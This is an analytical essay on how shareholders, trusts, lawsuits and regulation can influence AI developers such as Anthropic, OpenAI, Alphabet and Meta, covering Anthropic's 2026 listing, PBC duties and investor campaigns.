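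Anthropic's shareholders have always been able, in principle, to remove the trust's powers. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) explained that most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could act without it. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who designed the trust, defended this override as a protection for shareholders.

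The listing has tied the override more closely to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On this reading, a safeguard once presented as protection for shareholders now depends mainly on the company's managers and employees. Employees would take part through Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. They lose that stock if they join a competitor, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

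Outside shareholders could also sue to make the trust follow its agreement, but hardly any would qualify. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing and until the case ends. At $90 a share, 10% of Class A would cost around $100 billion. Anyone who first bought Anthropic stock at the listing would also have to wait until November 2027 to sue.

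### Suing over the PBC duty

Qualifying to sue over Anthropic's duty as a PBC is much easier. Section 365 of Delaware's corporate statute imposes the duty to balance, and Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce it. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Short summaries such as SoftwareSeni's *Can AI governance survive the public markets* give the test as 2% or $2 million, but the dollar figure doesn't apply to private companies.

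Anthropic's chief financial officer sold shares at about $90 to $92 on 27 November, according to Rao's *SEC Form 4* (2026). At that price, about 22,000 shares are enough to sue, whereas 2% of the company would cost about $31 billion. At OpenAI only the 2% test applies. A 2% stake was worth $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation, 5,000 times Anthropic's threshold, and that amount rises with the company's value. A medium-sized pension fund could therefore sue over Anthropic's balancing, but at OpenAI only Microsoft and a few other very large holders could. Holders of non-voting stock can also qualify, because the test is based on shares rather than votes.

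Shareholders would find it hard to win a lawsuit at either company. Under Section 365, directors meet their duty if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose Anthropic's board read a report warning that a new model could help cyberattackers, heard the safety team's objections, and released the model because it expected the benefits to be greater. A judge who thought the release reckless would still have to consider whether any person of sound judgment could have approved it. Shareholders would have a better chance if the directors had never read the report, or if one of them had a private interest in the release.

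The statute also doesn't treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's charter says so, and many charters protect directors from paying damages for less serious breaches. Only shareholders can sue under the balancing duty, not the other people a PBC affects. A shareholder could use the duty to argue that directors had given profit too little weight, although OpenAI's rule on safety decisions would weaken that argument against its directors.

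Anthropic wrote in 2023 that PBC status allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public, and it created the trust to provide some of that accountability.

### Does insulation make AI development safer?

Anthropic argues that ordinary corporate rules work badly when a company's products can harm people who never deal with it. Shareholders can elect and sue directors, but those people can't. Defenders of insulating companies from investor pressure therefore reason that shareholders will press for speed, that someone they can't remove will resist, and that the company can withstand the delay. Their argument depends on all three claims, and the evidence for each is mixed.

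Shareholders have a reason to press for speed, because they profit from early releases and bear only part of any harm. But those who filed AI proposals at Meta and Alphabet in 2026 mostly asked for reports and risk assessments, and diversified funds have their own reasons to fear damage to the wider economy. Developers insulated from investor control can still face pressure for speed from competitors that may release first and from employees who own stock. Rijo reports that Google can also tie some of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

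Whether the founders will resist investor pressure depends partly on their own financial interests. At $90 a share, each Anthropic founder's 240 million shares are worth about $21.6 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which arguably removes most of their personal gain from a rushed release. But the remaining 48 million shares would still be worth $4.3 billion, and a founder who cares about the charities receiving the rest also has a reason to want a high share price. The pledges may not reduce the founders' power, since the Class F share doesn't depend on their holdings. Rijo adds that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

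The trust is a better test of the argument, because its trustees gain nothing from a higher share price. Defenders can cite its right to elect a board majority and one check on releases. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer normally judge whether the risks are acceptable. According to Sharma, both the board and the trust must approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' AI already creating similar risks. A company racing its competitors could easily end up making that case.

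Critics doubt that the trust would use its powers against management. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The trust's public record so far consists mainly of appointing directors, which doesn't show whether it would block a profitable model. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within days, which is a reason for doubt.

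Other critics worry that the guardians will be too strong. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission, and a later political dispute led seven US states to sell pension holdings worth almost $1 billion. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members "couldn't easily be removed" however much damage they did to Unilever, and he sees the same problem at OpenAI. Such guardians do answer to almost nobody, but they need the power to cost shareholders money in order to delay a dangerous model. Law professors Fan and Nguyen would rely less on each company's design and change corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups.

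On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay counts in Anthropic's favour, because a month earlier Mowshowitz had read its S-1 as a sign that it would not slow down on its own. It is weaker evidence that the company is insulated from investor pressure. Anthropic had not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company, so its shareholders had no chance to vote on the decision, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

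Sharma suggests that companies work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic can clearly afford a delay of that length. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and private sale, and Mowshowitz counted $131 billion already on hand. In the year from 30 September, $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due, an average of about $17 billion every 90 days, and it would keep earning money from its existing models during a delay.

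A pause of several years could give investors leverage over Anthropic. Zinner puts the company's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and the company is counting on future growth to pay for them. If the pause stopped that growth, Anthropic would probably have to raise more money, and new investors could refuse to provide it unless the company changed course.

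## What investors can still change

An investor influences a company by getting it to do something it would not otherwise have done. A resolution therefore counts as influence only if the board acts on it, whether or not it passes. Because companies often do what investors want for their own reasons, judging whether investors caused a change requires looking at its timing and at any sign that the company had already planned or resisted it.

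Investors want four kinds of change from AI developers: disclosure, board process, safety practice and the pace of development. These get more expensive roughly in that order. A report takes some staff time, while delaying a model can cost billions in revenue.

### Votes at Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so they are a useful comparison for Alphabet and Meta. In 2026 shareholders at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta voted on similar requests for a report on how data centres and AI would affect the company's climate targets. Those results come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting. Microsoft's closest match is a December 2024 vote on a National Legal and Policy Center proposal for a report on the data used to train AI. The center also proposed such a report at Alphabet and Meta.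 The last column excludes the founders' votes, as in the earlier table.

| Proposal | Company | All votes cast | Without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and climate targets | Amazon, 2026 | 18.4% | No controlling holder |
| Data centres and climate targets | Alphabet, 2026 | 7.4% | 19% |
| Data centres and climate targets | Meta, 2026 | 6.9% | 22% |
| Data used for AI | Microsoft, 2024 | About 36% | No controlling holder |
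| Data used for AI | Alphabet, 2026 | 12.3% | 31% |
| Data used for AI | Meta, 2026 | 10.2% | 33% |

Outside shareholders gave these proposals about the same support whether or not a founder controlled the company. Unequal voting rights therefore explain the gap between the official support of 7% at Meta and 18% at Amazon, but not why neither proposal came near a majority. Even if Jeff Bezos, who holds under a tenth of Amazon's shares, voted against, support among the other shareholders was only about 21%.

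Average support for AI proposals at the three companies has also fallen, from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The founders' voting power hardly changed over those years, so either outside shareholders became less sympathetic or the proposals got worse. Both explanations are plausible. The 2026 average includes a proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council at Amazon, which won almost no votes, and Glass Lewis suggests that investors won't override a board unless the proponent has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

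Getting a shareholder proposal onto the ballot has become harder at Amazon too. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals of all kinds, and four of them reached a vote. In 2026, after SEC staff stopped reviewing most exclusions under Rule 14a-8, it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote.

Investors can also bargain with a proposal by offering to withdraw it. Two of the clearest examples at Microsoft date from October 2021. The company agreed to commission an independent review of the human rights effects of its technology contracts with police and other government agencies, and investors withdrew a proposal on the subject. It also agreed to study how to make its devices easier to repair, in exchange for investors withdrawing another proposal, and later made more parts and repair services available. These concessions pass the test fairly well, since Microsoft acted under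 a specific demand with a deadline. But the first mainly produced disclosure, and the second had nothing to do with AI. Amazon's record is harder to interpret, because sponsors withdrew three of the twelve proposals it tried to exclude in 2025, and they may have done so either because they won a concession or because they expected to lose.

Founder control probably affects this kind of bargaining more than it affects the vote count. Microsoft's managers, unlike Zuckerberg, have to consider that a proposal with 36% support could pass in a later year, or that the same shareholders could vote against a director.

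### Lawsuits

Shareholders have won binding commitments from founder-controlled companies through lawsuits. In 2025 Alphabet settled a derivative suit in which pension funds accused its directors of failing to prevent antitrust violations. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years, create a board committee for risk and compliance, and keep the reforms in place for at least four years. The spending averages $50 million a year, about 0.014% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue.

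The new committee may matter more than the money. Alphabet's audit committee previously handled this work, and in 2026 the board pointed to the new committee when it opposed adding AI to the audit committee's charter. An antitrust lawsuit thus changed the board process that Alphabet now cites for AI. Alphabet might have made some of these changes anyway, because two federal courts had by then found that Google held illegal monopolies, which gave the company its own reasons to improve compliance.

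Meta's case ended differently. Shareholders, including the California teachers' pension fund, wanted Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers to repay the company about $8 billion. They alleged that the defendants had let Facebook break a 2012 privacy order, which led to a $5 billion federal fine. The parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, before Zuckerberg testified. The amount, disclosed that November, was $190 million, about 2.4% of what the shareholders had sought. Such a payment may make directors more careful, but it does not itself change how the company handles data.

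A judge decides a derivative suit, so a controlling shareholder can't vote it down. Shareholders must show that the board couldn't fairly decide whether the company should sue, which in Delaware means casting doubt on the impartiality of at least half of the directors. A founder's influence over the board can help them show this, but being elected by a founder's votes isn't enough by itself to show that a director lacks independence.

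Recent laws make such suits harder. Delaware's Senate Bill 21, passed in March 2025, protects many deals between a company and its controlling shareholder if independent directors or the other shareholders approve them. It also mostly restricts what shareholders can inspect before they sue to formal documents, such as minutes and board papers. The limit on records does more damage to suits about poor oversight than the protection for deals does, because emails are often the best evidence of what directors knew.

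Texas went further in 2025 by letting listed companies bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set stake of up to 3%, the threshold SpaceX chose. Such a rule would have stopped the pension funds that sued Alphabet. If the board proposed a move to Texas, a founder with a voting majority could approve it and so help decide which state's law governs future suits, though the founder's votes couldn't defeat a suit that shareholders had already brought.

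### Campaigns before a listing

A company should be most open to persuasion when it is about to sell shares, because it needs investors' money. SpaceX's listing was a test of this. On 13 May 2026, before the company published its listing document, the heads of New York State's, New York City's and California's public pension systems wrote to Musk and two other executives. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), who represented funds with more than $1 trillion, asked for one vote per share or a seven-year sunset clause, a chief executive others could remove, a mostly independent board with a separate chair, and no mandatory arbitration. They also asked SpaceX to forgo the 3% threshold for derivative suits, and to let independent directors and unaffiliated shareholders approve large deals with Musk's other companies.

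In June the Council of Institutional Investors led a second letter with 13 signatories. By then SpaceX had published its terms, and the Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026) lists much the same objections. As a fallback on voting rights, the signatories asked for a slightly softer sunset, "within a reasonable period" instead of seven years. They also warned that letting insiders sell early could make it harder for public buyers to trace their shares to the offering, which they need to do to sue over a misleading prospectus.

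SpaceX listed that month with its terms on voting, arbitration and lawsuits intact. On the main demands the letters changed nothing.

Levine and colleagues had themselves explained why their threat was weak. Their funds track broad stock indices, so once SpaceX joined those indices they would hold its shares whatever they thought of its governance. They described SpaceX as likely to become "an unavoidable holding", which gave them good reason to care about its terms but little power to negotiate them. Other buyers were eager, and the shares rose sharply in the first days of trading.

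The campaign over Anthropic was about safety as well as shareholder rights. In September 2026, SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, called on the company to delay its IPO, according to Investing.com's *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. It later asked Goldman Sachs, one of the banks selling the shares, and Morgan Stanley to postpone the offering. On 10 November it urged prospective buyers to be cautious.

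New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, joined in mid-October, asking Anthropic to pause the listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. His argument drew on the company's own warnings, including Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic contacted him within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). But the city's pension funds, which managed about $330 billion, had only a small exposure to Anthropic of under $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, a Chinese summary of a CNBC report.

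Anthropic listed on 19 November, later than first expected, but the delay is weak evidence that the letters had an effect. Reuters' *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026) shows that the company had already pushed back its timetable by early September, before SOC's call became public. Anthropic also made a real improvement in safety practice on 15 October, just after Levine's letter, when it announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get employee-level access to assess the risks of its models. The letter may have added some urgency, but it probably wasn't the cause, since a company could hardly negotiate such an arrangement in a day or two. 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) notes that Amodei had already proposed outside auditors in September, with support from Altman and Musk.

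Investors did change the price of the listing. After Anthropic told them that quarterly revenue growth had slowed to 45%, from more than 100%, some began to consider a valuation of about $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion, according to now財經's *【Anthropic】紐約市審計長去信CEO 促叫停IPO直至解決安全疑慮*, which relays a Reuters report. By late November the shares implied a value of about $1.55 trillion. Slower growth seems to have reduced what investors would pay for Anthropic far more than the safety warnings did.

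### Money without votes

Some investors have had great influence at OpenAI without voting rights. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did. No investor could overrule the board.

But investors could make Altman's removal very hard to sustain. Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The board risked governing a company with almost no staff, and Altman returned after four days. Most of the directors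 who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

This is the clearest case of investor influence in the industry, although investors needed the staff to make it work. It changed board process and weakened the body meant to check management. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over AI safety, so the outcome was not necessarily a defeat for safety. But a board that wanted to stop a dangerous release would face the same threat.

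Employees have since used their leverage in the other direction. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at the leading laboratories called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response. No investor campaign has had a comparable effect on the pace of development.

In March 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, with $10 billion due first and the rest later in the year. The contract let SoftBank cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October and received the rest of the money.

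OpenAI already wanted to restructure, but under SoftBank's terms it stood to lose up to $20 billion if it didn't do so in time. The old structure had capped investors' returns, and the new one gave them ordinary shares with no cap. The safety conditions in the final deal came from the two attorneys general, not from investors. Private funding rounds are likely to remain important at OpenAI, because Altman called a stock-market listing "ill-advised" in September 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*).

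A large investor could in principle use the same kind of contract to demand an outside safety audit before each payment. But the investors rich enough to set terms are usually betting on fast growth, which gives them little reason to demand one. Sharma thinks investors should test whether a developer would still have the authority to pause a release after missing a revenue target. A pension fund would do well to ask this, but the answer may depend on the larger investors who set the target.

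### Selling the shares

An investor who can't persuade a company may prefer to sell. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen show in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) why this has little effect on a listed company's cost of capital, the return that investors require for holding its shares. When some investors sell, others must hold more of the company than they otherwise would, and they want a slightly higher return for the added risk. A simple model of this kind gives the increase as:

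extra return = P × (σ² / σₘ²) × (1 − ρ²) × w × f / (1 − f)

Here P is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, σ and σₘ measure how much the company's shares and the whole market fluctuate, and ρ is the correlation between the company and the rest of the market. The company makes up a fraction w of the market, and investors with a fraction f of all wealth refuse to hold its shares.

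Suppose a developer makes up 4% of the market, the market risk premium is 5%, annual volatility is 30% for the developer's shares and 16% for the market, and the correlation between their returns is 0.7. If investors with a tenth of all wealth sold their shares, the developer's required return would rise by about 0.04 percentage points, for example from 10% to 10.04%, which is too little to make any company cancel a model. If investors with half of all wealth sold, it would rise by only about 0.36 points. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divesting investors would need more than 80% of all wealth to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

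A very large sale of shares might hurt a company for a while, because economists find that large flows into and out of shares move prices more than models like this one predict. Refusing to buy new shares does more harm to a company that urgently needs cash. That could one day apply to Anthropic, which has huge computing commitments, but it doesn't apply to Alphabet, which had no trouble selling new shares in June 2026.

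*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting them. In its model, selling lowers the share price, which attracts buyers who care only about profit and undoes much of the effect. Voting works better: if most shareholders care even slightly about the harm a company causes, and each holds only a small stake, a majority will vote for the less harmful policy because it costs each of them little. This result requires that shareholders can decide the policy, but at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX the founders decide. At Amazon and Microsoft, shareholders could in principle press a policy on the board, but most of them have not supported even a request for a report.

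Index funds can't sell a company's shares while it stays in the index, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicts that most institutional investors will end up effectively indexing the big AI companies. Index funds can vote, and the largest managers hold enough shares to decide close contests at companies where all shares have equal votes. But in February 2025 SEC staff warned that a manager with more than 5% of a company might lose the right to file the short ownership report meant for passive investors if it made its votes for directors conditional on specific changes. Index managers also compete on low fees, so they have little reason to spend much on improving a company that their rivals also hold.

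### Public policy

Governments have obtained commitments that shareholders couldn't. In 2026 Alphabet's shareholders voted down proposals to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter and to have outsiders assess AI misinformation. On 29 September, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Founder control at Google, Meta and SpaceX didn't prevent these commitments, nor did OpenAI's lack of public shareholders.

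The accord is voluntary, a weakness it shares with advisory proposals. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so nobody can yet tell how demanding the audits will be. There is also no good evidence that investors brought the accord about, and several of the companies' own leaders had already backed outside audits that month.

A developer that alone pays for audits or delays a model may lose ground to its rivals, and its shareholders bear the loss. Investors can't solve this problem, but a government can remove much of the disadvantage by binding all developers to the same rule. Tariq Fancy, who once ran sustainable investing at BlackRock, made a more general version of this argument in 2021. He concluded that responsible investing changes little in the real economy, and that it can do harm by persuading the public that markets will fix problems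 that need laws.

Fancy's first point fits the record on AI well. The second is less convincing, because pension funds can press companies and governments at once, and several of the officials who wrote to SpaceX, including Levine and DiNapoli, are elected politicians with a public platform. Supporting regulation is probably the best use of an investor's effort if the aim is to make AI development safer or slower, but it gives investors no special power. AI companies and their backers also lobby, with far more money, and a law may take years. It would also be harder to prove that one pension fund's support changed a law than to prove that the fund changed a company's committee structure.

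Regulation would also strengthen shareholder lawsuits, which have worked better than any other tool against controlling founders. The suits against Alphabet's and Meta's directors both concerned alleged breaches of law, and judges are far more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking a risk that turned out badly. If a statute required outside audits and the board of a Delaware company ignored repeated failures, shareholders would have a much stronger case than they do today when a board merely releases a model too soon.
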